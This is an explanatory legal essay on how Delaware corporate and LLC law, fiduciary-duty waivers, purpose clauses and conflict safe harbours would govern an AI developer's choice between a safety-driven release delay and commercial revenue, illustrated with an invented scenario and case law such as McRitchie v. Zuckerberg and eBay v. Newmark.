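# Governing an AI developer's safety-versus-commercial decisions through its corporate structure

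## Who controls an AI developer and what the law expects of them

Corporate governance is the set of rules, some in statutes and some in a company's founding documents, that determines who makes the company's decisions and whose interests they must serve. People who worry about AI have taken an interest in it because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, have adopted unusual governance terms that they say are meant to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. Readers need to know roughly what the law would require without those terms in order to judge them.

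A made-up decision helps. An AI developer has a new model ready for release. Its safety staff ask for a three-month delay to run more tests and strengthen the safeguards. The delay would cost $4 billion in revenue, and it would lower, by an amount nobody can state with confidence, the risk that the model does serious harm to people outside the company. (The figures are invented, and so is the company.)

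The decision is hard because the people who would pay for the delay are mostly not the people it would protect. Economists call a cost that a business imposes on others without bearing it a negative externality. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the Delaware judge Laster (2024) gives the usual example of a factory that switches to a cheaper, dirtier process, where the owners keep all of the savings while the surrounding community breathes most of the smoke. To put some more invented numbers on the AI case, suppose the harm would do $500 billion of damage and the delay cuts its probability by two percentage points. The delay is then worth $10 billion to the world at large, well above its cost of up to $4 billion. But if lawsuits and lost customers would make the company bear only $50 billion of that damage, the delay is worth just $1 billion to its owners. A board that counted only its owners'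 interests would therefore release, even though it would wait if it counted everyone's.

### The people who could decide

In most companies the chief executive would decide between safety and commercial goals, perhaps after an argument with the head of safety. The chief executive's authority comes from the board of directors. Delaware's corporation statute says the board directs the business and affairs of every corporation, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Once the board has made a decision, the officers may have to carry it out even if they disagree. Laster describes this as a duty of obedience, which officers owe as the company's agents and directors do not. So a chief executive who privately agreed with the safety staff could still have to release a model on schedule or resign.

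Stockholders elect the directors and vote on certain large changes, such as a merger or a charter amendment, but they do not manage the company. A stockholder who wants the delay therefore cannot order it, but one with enough votes can replace directors who refuse it. The controlling entity here is the person or body that can choose a majority of the directors or otherwise direct the company's decisions. It need not own most of the company. Mark Zuckerberg held about 13.6% of Meta's equity when a stockholder sued him in the case that Laster decided, but he had firm majority control because each share of his class carries ten votes.

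The controlling entity can also be an organisation. According to Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints every director of the OpenAI business while owning about 26% of its stock. He adds that a safety committee of the foundation's board has authority that could extend to halting a release. Ebrahim reads the 26% as a sign that the nonprofit has given up nearly three-quarters of its control, but this confuses its share of the company's value with its power to pick the board, which it kept. At Anthropic, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors. In either company, then, someone other than the managers or the investors might make the final decision on the three months.

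### Legal forms, and why Delaware matters

A corporation is a legal person separate from its owners, who hold its stock and elect its board. Its charter, filed with the state, sets its basic terms. A limited liability company (LLC), like a corporation, shields its owners from the company's debts, but it is governed by a contract among its members called the operating agreement, which can change even the duties of the people in charge. In a limited partnership, a general partner manages the business, limited partners invest money, and a partnership agreement serves the same purpose as an LLC's operating agreement.

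A nonprofit corporation has no owners and may not distribute profits to private persons. The form's weakness, according to Latsonas (2026) in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, is that donors and intended beneficiaries cannot sue to have the money used as they expected, and oversight rests largely with state attorneys general. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. In a purpose trust, trustees hold property or powers to pursue a stated purpose rather than to benefit particular people. Founders can stack these forms, as OpenAI has done with several of them.

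An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it operates, and the law of the state it chooses governs relations among its directors, officers and stockholders. Ebrahim notes that OpenAI's foundation and its business are both headquartered in California but incorporated in Delaware. Delaware's Court of Chancery hears a large share of the country's important corporate disputes, without a jury, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

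Delaware has a reason not to toughen its ordinary rules for the sake of AI safety. Laster acknowledges that the state has about a million people and cannot force anyone to use its corporations. If its legislature tried to regulate externalities for the whole country, companies that disliked the result could incorporate elsewhere. He concludes that state corporate law is the wrong tool for that job. If he is right, stricter expectations of an AI developer will have to come from regulation or from terms that the developer writes into its own documents.

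### Care, loyalty and how courts review a decision

Directors and officers manage other people's property, so they owe fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and to decide with proper attention. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, not for themselves or a third party. A controlling stockholder also owes duties, though they are sometimes more limited. When it only exercises its voting power, it must not harm the company or the minority stockholders knowingly or through gross negligence. A parent that replaced a board to force through a $4 billion delay might have to defend against a claim that it breached this duty.

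Laster distinguishes the standard of conduct, which is what a director's duties require, from the standard of review, which is how closely a court examines the director's decision. Most of directors' practical freedom comes from the difference between the two. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors with no personal stake in a decision acted on an informed basis and in good faith, and ask only whether someone could rationally have thought the decision good for the stockholders. Under enhanced scrutiny, which applies chiefly when a board defends against a takeover or sells the company, the decision must fall within a range of reasonable choices. Under entire fairness, which applies to conflicted decisions, the defendants must prove that the process and the result were fair. Many charters, including Meta's, also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness,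 though not for bad faith or disloyalty.

The outcome then depends on what counts as a conflict. A director has one when he or she is a party to the transaction, or gets something from it that the other stockholders do not get in proportion to their shares. Owning a lot of the company's stock is not a conflict. The plaintiff in the Meta case argued that Zuckerberg's holding of about $67.6 billion created a conflict, but Laster cited a long line of decisions that treat stock ownership as a reason to trust directors, since they gain when the other stockholders gain. A director with a fortune in the developer's shares who votes against the three-month delay has an incentive that would worry the safety staff, but a Delaware court would count it in the director's favour.

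Entire fairness would apply if, for example, the developer's controlling stockholder also sold it computing capacity and pushed for an early release to sell more. A 2025 statute, SB 21, softened the review even in such cases by creating safe harbours, procedures that protect a conflicted decision if the company follows them. Cadwalader's *SB 21 Survives* explains that most transactions with a controlling stockholder now get business judgment review if either a disinterested board committee or disinterested stockholders approve them, the latter in an informed and uncoerced vote. Deals that take a company private face separate rules. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on February 27, 2026. According to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026), if the company has met the conditions, neither damages nor court orders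 undoing the deal are available against directors, officers or controllers.

Simply choosing a release date, though, involves no transaction with anyone, so the business judgment rule would cover it unless a director stands to gain separately from the choice.

### How much room directors have to wait

Directors of a traditional for-profit corporation have wide discretion under Delaware law. Latsonas writes that such a corporation has a single aim, to maximise its stockholders' profits. That is roughly the aim the Delaware cases hold directors to, but it overstates how far the law restricts what they may do. Directors look to the company's long-term value, with no fixed horizon, and may consider workers, customers or the public at large as long as they do so as a means to that value. Laster goes further and says directors "can and should" consider harm to society and the economy, because a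 company whose conduct makes it a pariah will not create durable value for its own stockholders.

A board that wanted the three-month delay could easily justify it in the minutes on commercial grounds. A disaster would bring lawsuits, hostile regulation and the loss of business customers, and a reputation for caution is worth money. Although nobody could prove this reasoning correct, the board would not be required to do so.

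The same rule protects the opposite decision. Laster discusses an earlier case, *Nemec v. Shrader*, in which a company was about to sell one of its businesses at a price worth some $700 a share. It first bought out its retired executives at $162.46 a share, as its contract with them allowed, which left about $60 million more for the other shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court found no breach. Laster adds that the directors could just as lawfully have spared the retirees the buyout, on the theory that current employees would notice and work harder. A board's choice to delay a release for the public's benefit seems much the same, and a court will let the board decide whether to wait or release.

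Two limits apply regardless of the directors' motives. First, once a board has decided to sell the company for cash, it must get the best price for the stockholders. In *Revlon* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had breached their duty of loyalty by favouring a bidder partly because he would protect the company's noteholders. On that reasoning, the directors of an ordinary corporation could not accept a lower cash offer because the bidder promised to be more careful with the technology. The second limit favours safety, because directors may not knowingly break the law for profit, even when the expected penalty is smaller than the gain. If a statute required the extra three months of testing, the directors could not use the $4 billion to justify skipping it.

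### The craigslist case: when directors disclaim profit

In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chandler (2010) dealt with directors who would not claim that their decisions served long-run value. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned most of craigslist, the classified-advertising site, and ran it largely as a community service, charging only for job postings in some cities and apartment listings in New York. In 2004 eBay paid $32 million, including $8 million each to Newmark and Buckmaster, in a deal that gave it 28.4% of the company. Three years later eBay launched a competing site, as its contract permitted. The two men responded by adopting a rights plan, or poison pill, which dilutes the stake of anyone who buys more than a set amount of stock. They also staggered the board elections so that eBay could no longer choose a director on its own, and offered new shares on terms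 that eBay declined, which cut its stake to 24.9%.

Craigslist's founders defended the rights plan as a way to protect the company's public-service culture after their deaths. Chandler, who then headed the Court of Chancery, struck down the plan and the share offer and let the staggered board stand. He expressed some admiration for the founders' wish to serve communities, but reasoned that they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money, and that directors of such a company must act to promote its value for its stockholders.

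Chandler's ruling was limited. He applied enhanced scrutiny because the case concerned a takeover defence, and he noted that under the business judgment rule courts do not question rational judgments about how charity, higher wages or a corporate culture will eventually increase stockholder value. He also found that the founders had acted to punish eBay. eBay had asked him to undo three defensive measures, not to make craigslist charge for its listings. The case does establish that a board takes a risk when it announces that it is permanently giving up stockholder value, at least if there is a stockholder to object. Chandler observed that nobody would have complained if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only owners affected. For an AI developer with outside investors, the risky course is to record that the delay will cost them $4 billion, that they will never recover any of it, and that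 the board is going ahead anyway because delaying is right. That may be the board's honest reason, but ordinary corporate law accommodates it less well than any other.

### The Meta case: whose interests count

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, invoked the same duties in a complaint over the harm he thought the company did. Most of Meta's public stockholders are institutions that invest across the whole market. If Meta raises its profits by damaging the wider economy, those investors can lose more on their other holdings than they gain on Meta. McRitchie argued that directors who serve "stockholders" must therefore take that damage into account. He cited press reports that Meta had put user engagement ahead of safety, and contrasted the $5 billion Meta cited for safety with the $44 billion it spent buying back its own stock in 2021.

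Laster dismissed the case in April 2024, holding that a company's directors owe their duties to its stockholders as investors in that company, not as owners of other companies, employees or members of the public. He conceded that no Delaware court had ever said this explicitly, and derived the rule from assumptions in earlier decisions. For instance, courts reviewing mergers had never asked whether the seller's stockholders also held shares in the buyer, which they would have had to ask if stockholders' other investments counted.

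Laster thought the concern about externalities was the best part of the plaintiff's argument, and he gave two replies. The first, which draws on the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, is that what is good for a diversified portfolio may be bad for the public. An investor who owns several competitors gains if they all cut output and raise prices. The second is that regulation is the better remedy. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, had argued for years that society should regulate companies and expect them to seek profit. Laster acknowledges that Strine has since grown more sympathetic to reforming corporate law itself, on the ground that companies use their power to weaken the regulation meant to restrain them. That argument seems to deserve more weight than the opinion gives it, but a trial judge bound by Supreme Court precedent could hardly have acted on it.

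Meta's own stockholders cannot make its directors count harm to the rest of the economy, and outsiders have even less power to do so. Directors owe no fiduciary duties to customers, employees or communities. Creditors may sue on the company's behalf once it is insolvent, but even then directors owe them no such duties. Someone injured by a model may have an ordinary claim for the injury, and Ebrahim mentions several such suits against OpenAI, including for negligence and wrongful death. Those suits seek redress for harm already done and give nobody a right to have the board weigh the harm properly before release.

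### Permission, obligation and power

The ruling for Meta left directors' discretion intact. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) finds the outcome unsurprising but criticizes the opinion's broad wording for casting doubt on an equally settled point, that a board may choose to limit the harm its company does even though nobody can compel it to.

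The directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation are therefore permitted to favour safety, within the limits that the craigslist case marks. They can grant the three-month delay or refuse it with equally little fear of a court. A charter or operating agreement could oblige them to favour safety, through a term that would put them in breach if they refused the delay for the sake of the $4 billion. Laster points out that a charter can redirect directors' duties in this way. Such a term has little effect unless somebody who cares about it has standing, the right to bring the claim to court. Another option is to leave the directors' duties unchanged and give another body the power to stop the release or replace the directors who approved it.

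A company can have trustees with power over its board, a legal duty to put safety first, or someone willing to enforce that duty, without having the others. Trustees who can replace the board have power over whether a release is delayed for safety, even if no document obliges them to use it. Directors may have a strict duty to put safety first when the only people able to sue them are investors who would rather have the revenue.

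## Changing fiduciary duties in an operating agreement

An LLC gives founders the most freedom to require the people in control to put safety first, or to protect them from investors if they do, because its operating agreement can change nearly every duty. Suppose the hypothetical developer with the three-month decision is an LLC. Outside investors hold most of the interests in it, and a small company serves as its manager. A nonprofit parent owns the manager and chooses who runs it. The parent is the controlling entity, and its mission is the safe development of AI.

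### What the statutes allow

Section 18-1101(b) of the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* makes it state policy to give "the maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". Section 18-1101(c) applies that policy to duties. An operating agreement may expand, restrict or eliminate the duties that a member, a manager or any "other person" has to the company or to anyone bound by the agreement. It may not eliminate the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which is part of every contract under Delaware law.

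Section 18-1101(e) lets an operating agreement limit or remove liability for breaching a duty or the agreement itself, unless the breach is a bad-faith violation of the implied covenant. In *Feeley v. Nhaocg, LLC* (2012), Laster explained why the difference between the two subsections matters. Nobody can breach a duty that the agreement has eliminated, but if the agreement eliminates only the liability, the duty survives and a court can still enforce it by other means, such as an injunction or an order undoing a transaction. If the developer's agreement eliminated only liability, its investors could not collect any of the $4 billion from a manager who waited, but they could still ask a judge to declare the delay a breach and forbid the manager to prolong it.

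Section 17-1101 of the Delaware Code, *Construction and application of chapter and partnership agreement* (2026), gives partners in a limited partnership the same freedom, with the same exception for the implied covenant. In 2004, the legislature added the power to eliminate duties, after the Delaware Supreme Court remarked in *Gotham Partners* (2002) that partners could restrict their duties but not eliminate them.

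For some years it was unclear whether managers owed fiduciary duties when an operating agreement did not mention them, because the LLC Act did not list any. In January 2012 Leo Strine, then head of the Court of Chancery, concluded in *Auriga Capital v. Gatz Properties* that managers owe them by default. Taylor (2012), in *LLC Fiduciary Duties in Delaware Private Equity and Venture Capital*, thought that no earlier decision had examined the point so thoroughly. That November the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the result but called Strine's discussion of default duties "dictum without any precedential value", meaning that the case had not required it. The *Feeley* decision came three weeks later, as Weil's *Fiduciary Duty Bound Part 2* recounts. Laster had to decide the question there, and he reached the same answer as Strine but gave Strine's opinion no more weight than a law review article.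 One of his reasons was that section 18-1101(c) would make little sense if managers had no duties for an agreement to expand, restrict or eliminate.

In 2013 the Delaware legislature settled whether managers owe fiduciary duties by default. Section 18-1104 already provided that "the rules of law and equity" govern any case the Act does not cover, and the amendment added that these include the rules "relating to fiduciary duties". Managers therefore owe the duties unless the agreement changes them, while passive members do not. The Court of Chancery quoted *Feeley* for that rule as recently as October 2025. Section 18-1106 lets the state amend the Act again, and amendments normally bind existing companies, so founders cannot lock in the law under which they wrote their agreement.

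### Why a controlling parent needs a clause

The developer's manager owes duties to the investors, but the manager is a shell that does what its parent decides. If only the manager owed duties, the parent could use it to strip the business of its assets and leave the investors with a claim against a company with no assets.

Allen (1991), then head of the Court of Chancery, dealt with this problem in *In re USACafes, L.P. Litigation*. USACafes, a limited partnership, had sold its assets for $72.6 million. Two brothers, Sam and Charles Wyly, owned all of the company that was its general partner. The investors complained that the buyer had paid the Wylys and their fellow directors another $15 million to $17 million, partly for promises not to compete and partly by forgiving loans. The directors replied that they owed duties only to the general partner's stockholders, who were the Wylys themselves.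 Allen rejected this argument, reasoning that a person who controls someone else's property may not deliberately use it to benefit himself and harm the owner, unless the owner has agreed.

Later judges applied the rule to companies as well as to directors. In *Wallace v. Wood* (1999), investors in a cable television partnership sued the general partner's parent companies, among others. The partnership agreement capped borrowing for acquisitions at 20% of the money raised. The investors alleged that the defendants evaded the cap by borrowing through an affiliate, then collected millions in fees on the systems they bought. The court let the fiduciary claims against the parents proceed because the complaint described in enough detail how the parents controlled the partnership's property. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Rules on a Controller's Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty* (2020) describes a more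 recent case, *77 Charters*, in which the court repeated that a remote controller has limited duties but must not use its control to benefit itself at the entity's expense.

If a nonprofit parent ordered a three-month delay, the investors would argue that it had broken this rule by using their property to advance its own mission, at a cost of $4 billion, and that an advantage need not be cash. The parent would reply that it had gained nothing. It has a respectable defence, because the defendants in *USACafes* and *Wallace* were accused of enriching themselves, not of forgoing revenue to protect the public. It also has some protection against claims of carelessness. In *Feeley*, Laster dismissed a gross negligence claim against the man who controlled an LLC's manager, because the courts had not extended *USACafes* beyond the duty of loyalty, but he let the same claim proceed against the manager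 itself.

Some lawyers dislike the *USACafes* doctrine. Kentucky Business Entity Law (2020), a legal blog, calls the case "highly questionable", and the law firm Morris James reports that defendants in another 2020 case tried to persuade the Court of Chancery to depart from it. Laster himself acknowledged that the Delaware Supreme Court could hold that investors who bargain for an entity as their fiduciary are owed duties only by that entity. Until it does, a parent that expects to sacrifice profit has good reason to get the investors' agreement in advance rather than challenge the doctrine in court, and Allen's rule makes an exception for such agreements. The clause should cover the parent by name or description, which section 18-1101(c) permits because it refers to any "other person" with duties.

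### Waiving the duties altogether

The simplest solution is a full waiver. An invented clause might read:

> Neither the Manager nor any person that controls it owes any fiduciary duty to the Company or its Members, and the Members waive every such duty that would otherwise exist at law or in equity.

The investors now have no fiduciary claim against the parent or the manager, whether the parent orders the delay or tells the manager to ignore the safety staff and release on schedule. The waiver also removes a claim that might have helped safety a little. Under the default duties, investors could sue the manager over a grossly negligent release that wrecked the company, although only over their own losses and not the public's.

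*On the Elimination of Fiduciary Duties* (Gold, 2006) defends the freedom to write such clauses. Gold argues that in some businesses the parties do better to allocate their risks before a dispute arises, because judges make mistakes and the prospect of those mistakes distorts business decisions. An AI developer's parent could use that argument, since it would not want a judge to decide with hindsight whether avoiding a danger that never materialised had been worth $4 billion. However, the argument depends on the people who sign the agreement bearing its consequences. The investors accepted the cost of a delay when they signed, but most of the harm from an early release would fall on people who didn't sign.

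Founders can write a narrower waiver, since the statute also lets them restrict duties without eliminating them. They could provide that nobody is liable for giving up revenue to reduce a risk of serious harm to the public, and keep the ordinary duties otherwise. Investors could not sue over a release delayed for that reason, but they could still sue a parent that rushed a release to benefit another business it owned. This seems to suit a safety mission better than a full waiver, although a parent with no such private interest would still be free to go ahead with the release.

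Laster held in *Feeley* that drafters must make an intention to eliminate fiduciary duties "plain and unambiguous". The agreement in that case shielded members from damages except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct, fraud or a material breach of contract. The managing member argued that this clause had eliminated its fiduciary duties. Laster held that it only limited damages, because its exceptions made sense only if the duties still existed. The agreement also provided for insurance against claims of fiduciary breach, which the company would have had no reason to buy if the duties had been eliminated.

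Weil's *Contractually Reimposing Fiduciary Duties in LLC Operating Agreement* warns that a clause meant to protect managers from liability may bring back fiduciary duties that another clause has removed. Morris James' *Chancery Addresses Whether LLC Agreement Modified or Eliminated Fiduciary Duties* covers a 2021 dispute over a clause intended "to restrict" fiduciary duties to the maximum extent permitted. "Restrict" and "eliminate" are separate options in the statute, so a founder who wants to eliminate the duties should use that word.

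### "Sole discretion"

Many agreements do not mention fiduciary duties and instead give the person in control discretion over particular decisions:

> The Manager may decide in its sole discretion when to release any model.

Delaware judges have often read "sole discretion" as something narrower than permission to do anything. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Cantor*, which Morris James discusses, the court took the phrase to mean that the general partner did not need anyone else's approval. The duty of loyalty still governed how the general partner used its discretion.

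Strine (2001), in *Miller v. American Real Estate Partners, L.P.*, considered a much stronger version. The investor Carl Icahn owned the partnership's general partner. One of his affiliates had raised its stake from 9.89% to 50.6% through an offering of new units, after which no one else could gather the 75% vote needed to remove him. The general partner then stopped paying distributions. According to the other investors, Icahn wanted the cash for ventures in which he had his own interests. The agreement gave the general partner sole discretion over distributions, and another clause let it consider "only such interests and factors as it desires", with no obligation to consider the partnership or its investors.

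Strine held that this was still not clear enough to remove the duty of loyalty. The agreements in two similar cases had expressly subordinated other legal duties to the general partner's discretion, but Icahn's subordinated only other contractual standards. Another clause preserved liability for disloyalty and bad faith, and the document offering the units to investors had described the general partner as a fiduciary. Strine observed that the original general partner usually writes such agreements alone, so it is fair to make it write clearly. He added that "a topic as important as this should not be addressed coyly." But he had little sympathy for investors who overlook a clear waiver, since they could buy corporate stock instead.

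Under the short clause above, the developer's investors could therefore claim that the parent had delayed a release disloyally. To prevent that claim, the agreement would also have to say that the manager need not consider the members' interests and that its discretion overrides any duty at law or in equity. The clause would then work much like a full waiver for decisions about releases. The investors could not challenge the manager for delaying a release, but neither they nor anyone else could challenge it for refusing to delay, since it would be as free to disregard the safety staff's report as the investors' returns.

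Icahn won dismissal anyway, though Strine left the plaintiffs free to file a better complaint. They had shown only a disagreement about the partnership's mission: they preferred steady distributions, and the general partner preferred long-term growth. A manager who still owed loyalty could defend the three-month delay the same way if it believed that caution would eventually prove worthwhile, so the additional wording matters when the manager does not believe that.

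### A good-faith standard

Other agreements replace the fiduciary duties with a contractual test:

> The Manager satisfies every duty it owes, under this agreement or at law, if it honestly believes that its decision is in the best interests of the Company.

Courts apply such a test as the parties defined it. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Norton v. K-Sea Trans. Partners* (2013), investors challenged a merger that their general partner had approved. The court held that the general partner only had to exercise its discretion in good faith, as the agreement used that term. Under the agreement, the general partner was conclusively presumed to have acted in good faith because it had obtained an appropriate opinion that the deal was fair. Many agreements contain safe harbours of this kind.

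Under the invented clause, investors who object to the delay must prove that the manager did not believe it was good for the company. That is hard if the minutes record commercial reasons for waiting and easier if they record only concern for public safety. The clause therefore has the same weakness as ordinary corporate law. Drafters can fix this by defining the company's best interests to include its mission. One of the agreements that Strine compared with Icahn's similarly protected conduct that the general partner reasonably believed to be consistent with the partnership's overall purposes.

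An investor who objects to a release without the delay must show that the manager did not honestly believe the release was good for the company. The clause therefore protects a manager that honestly but mistakenly believes this because it is overconfident about its own model. Adding "reasonably" to the clause, as in the agreement just mentioned, would let a court ask whether the belief had any sensible basis. It would also let investors challenge a delay that the evidence did not support.

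### A duty to a purpose

The clauses so far protect whoever decides, and none requires the manager to protect the public. The power to expand duties allows the founders to write something different:

> The Manager shall manage the Company so as to further the safe development of AI for the benefit of humanity.

The manager now has an obligation that it can breach by releasing a model too early, but someone must have the right to enforce that obligation. Section 18-1101(c) refers to duties owed to the company, to its members and managers, and to others bound by the agreement. Unless the drafters provide for someone else, the investors are therefore best placed to enforce the clause, as is the parent if it is a member. People harmed by a model would not gain a right to enforce it merely because the clause mentions humanity. The Delaware Code also provides for statutory public benefit LLCs,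 a ready-made form for founders who do not want to rely entirely on their own drafting.

If the manager delays, the investors can argue that it owes them the default duty of loyalty in addition to its duty under the purpose clause. The clause does not remove the duty of loyalty, and since courts insist on plain waivers, a judge might well hold that both duties apply. Section 18-1101(d) would give the manager some protection. Under that section, unless the agreement provides otherwise, a person who relies on its terms in good faith is not liable for breach of fiduciary duty. A manager who delayed because it honestly thought the purpose clause required delay could invoke that protection even if the court later read the clause differently.

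If the manager does not delay, a member can sue, but "safe development" is a vague standard. The manager could argue, perhaps correctly, that revenue pays for safety research or that customers would otherwise turn to a less careful rival. A court that treated Icahn's dispute with his investors as a difference of opinion about the mission would probably be reluctant to choose between two theories of how to make AI safe.

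How durable a purpose is also depends on the rules for amending it. Icahn's partnership was originally limited to real estate. In 1996 his affiliate used its majority to broaden the purpose so that the partnership could buy securities of any kind. The other investors learned of this from a notice, which included an admission that factors other than the partnership's best interests might influence Icahn's choice of investments.

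### Ranking the purpose above profit

A ranking clause answers the investors' argument that the manager has two duties:

> The Manager's duty to the purpose takes precedence over any duty to earn a return for the Members.

OpenAI adopted similar wording for its limited partnership. In *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) quote a notice to the partnership's investors that the general partner's duties to the mission and to OpenAI's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

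With this clause, investors who complain about the three-month delay have a weak case. The manager can admit that safety was its only reason and that the company will never recover the $4 billion, because the admission shows that it followed the agreement. The investors would have to argue that safety was a pretext and that the parent really wanted, for instance, to help a competitor in which it held a stake.

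The clause does less for someone who complains that the manager did *not* delay. It settles which duty prevails when the two conflict, but a manager who wants to release can deny that they conflict. All the arguments about funding research and outpacing careless rivals remain available to it, and it decides in the first instance whether they are sound. To take that decision away from the manager, the founders would have to specify the event that requires it to wait:

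> The Manager shall not release a model until the head of safety has certified in writing that the tests in Schedule A are complete.

If Schedule A includes the tests that the safety staff want, releasing on time would breach the agreement regardless of what the manager believes about the mission. A court would only have to decide whether the certificate exists. However, such a precise rule is rigid, and Schedule A will go out of date. The head of safety may also be an employee whom the manager can dismiss, so certification by someone the manager cannot dismiss would be a stronger safeguard.

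A general exculpation clause elsewhere in the agreement might weaken even this obligation. Section 18-1101(e) lets an agreement eliminate liability for breach of contract as well as breach of fiduciary duty, so the manager might owe no damages for ignoring the certificate. A court could still order the manager to wait, but whoever sought the order would have to know about the release beforehand and be willing to forgo a share of $4 billion, and outside investors may meet neither condition.

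### What the implied covenant adds

Every version of the agreement leaves the implied covenant in force, but the covenant does not let a court step in whenever the person in control behaves badly. The Delaware Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), the case of the retired executives' buyout. Besides their fiduciary claim, the retirees argued that the buyback violated the implied covenant. Three of the five justices rejected that argument, while the other two would have let the claim continue. In the majority's view, a party does not act in bad faith by using a contractual right it bargained for, even if the other side loses money as a result. Courts use the covenant to fill gaps left by developments that the parties could not have anticipated, not to protect people who failed to think of something or struck a poor bargain.

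Strine had already criticized the investors in *Miller* for using the covenant as a substitute for the fiduciary duties they feared the agreement had removed. They needed to start from particular terms in the agreement and explain why those terms must exclude the conduct, given how contrary it was to what the parties could reasonably expect.

On this approach, investors who signed an agreement giving the manager control over releases would struggle to argue that a three-month safety delay was unforeseeable. A member who wanted the delay would face the same difficulty, because disputes between safety staff and sales staff are easy to predict at an AI developer. If the agreement contains no testing requirement, a court is likely to conclude that the parties could have written one and did not.

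The covenant is more useful against an abuse that the parties would have forbidden had they thought of it. Suppose the agreement lets the parent buy out the investors at market value, and the parent delays the model mainly to lower that value before it buys, rather than for safety. The investors could argue that nobody had agreed to let the parent use its power over releases for this purpose. *Gerber v. Enter. Prods. Holdings, LLC* would give them some support. In that 2013 case, the Delaware Supreme Court revived investors' implied covenant claims even though the partnership agreement conclusively presumed the general partner's good faith.

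## Rules that settle conflicts of interest in advance

The general partner in *Gerber* could claim a presumption of good faith because its partnership agreement had set out how to clear a conflict of interest years before the dispute. Under such clauses, a judge mostly asks whether the people in control followed the agreed procedure, and much less whether their decision was fair. Founders of an AI developer might want similar rules for safety, so that they settle who decides on the three-month delay before $4 billion is at stake.

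Most of the case law comes from publicly traded partnerships, many of which run oil and gas pipelines. A sponsor sells units in the partnership to the public but keeps control through the general partner. The sponsor's other companies buy from the partnership, sell to it and sometimes merge with it, so conflicts are routine. In *Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP v. Bandera Master Fund LP*, Delaware Chief Justice Seitz (2022) observed that investors in such partnerships may have few rights beyond the written agreements, and that prospectuses generally warn them that the sponsor can make self-interested decisions at their expense.

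### Approval by a committee or by the other investors

The agreement in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Gerber v. Enterprise Products Holdings, LLC* (2013) had a fairly typical conflict clause. It applied whenever the general partner or one of its affiliates had a potential conflict of interest with the partnership or any partner. The general partner could then go ahead safely if any one of four things was true:

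- a majority of a designated committee of its board had approved the decision, which the agreement called Special Approval;
- a majority of the units had voted for it, leaving out those that the general partner and its affiliates owned;
- the terms were no worse for the partnership than those available from unrelated parties;
- the decision was fair and reasonable to the partnership, taking into account all the dealings between the two sides.

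The agreement then treated every partner as having approved the decision, and the decision breached neither the agreement nor any other legal duty. To apply either of the last two tests, a court would have to examine the terms of the deal. If a committee or an investor vote had approved the deal, the court would look only at who had approved it and how. The general partner chose which of the four to use, so one with a bad deal would naturally go to the committee. The trial judge in *Gerber* read the complaint as alleging that the general partner had done this.

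A refusal by the committee might not stop a deal. In *Norton v. K-Sea*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a similar clause created an optional safe harbour, so a general partner could skip all of these routes and rely on the agreement's general standard of good faith.

Courts apply the eligibility test for committee members quite literally. In *Gerber*, the members had to meet the New York Stock Exchange's independence rules. The plaintiff listed what the trial judge called "a host of connections" between them and Dan Duncan, who controlled the companies on both sides of the deal. None of these connections was on the exchange's list of disqualifying relationships, so the judge accepted the committee as independent, and the plaintiff did not contest this on appeal.

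In *Dieckman v. Regency*, the same literal reading worked against the general partner. A two-person committee and the unaffiliated investors had both approved Regency Energy Partners' merger with companies affiliated with its general partner. According to Midpage's case summary, *Dieckman v. Regency GP LP*, the investor Adrian Dieckman alleged that one committee member began evaluating the deal while still on the board of Sunoco, an affiliate, resigned days later to join the committee, and returned to that board on the day the merger closed. The general partner's 165-page proxy statement, the document asking investors for their votes, described the committee as independent.

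The trial court dismissed the case because the agreement had waived fiduciary duties and required hardly any disclosure. In 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed, holding that a general partner that seeks votes to gain a safe harbour has an implied obligation not to mislead the voters. Dieckman then won partial summary judgment on both safe harbours in 2019. According to Weil (2019), the two boards had overlapped for only five days, but the judge held that the committee had been invalid "from its inception". In *Dieckman v. Regency*, the Delaware Court of Chancery also found the proxy statement materially false and misleading in at least two respects.

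Losing both safe harbours did not make the merger unfair or end the lawsuit. The general partner still argued that it had relied on a bank's opinion, and the judge left that question open. Dieckman later appealed again, and the Delaware Supreme Court decided that appeal in November 2021 (*Dieckman v. Regency GP LP, et al*).

### Reliance on an expert

Many agreements add a clause on expert advice, which may apply to more than conflicts. Under the agreement in *Gerber*, the general partner was conclusively presumed to have acted in good faith if it relied on an expert's opinion about a matter it reasonably believed to be within the expert's competence. The expert is usually an investment bank, which provides a fairness opinion, a written view that the price is fair from a financial point of view. The general partner still makes the decision, but its reliance on the opinion settles whether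 it honestly thought the deal was good for the partnership.

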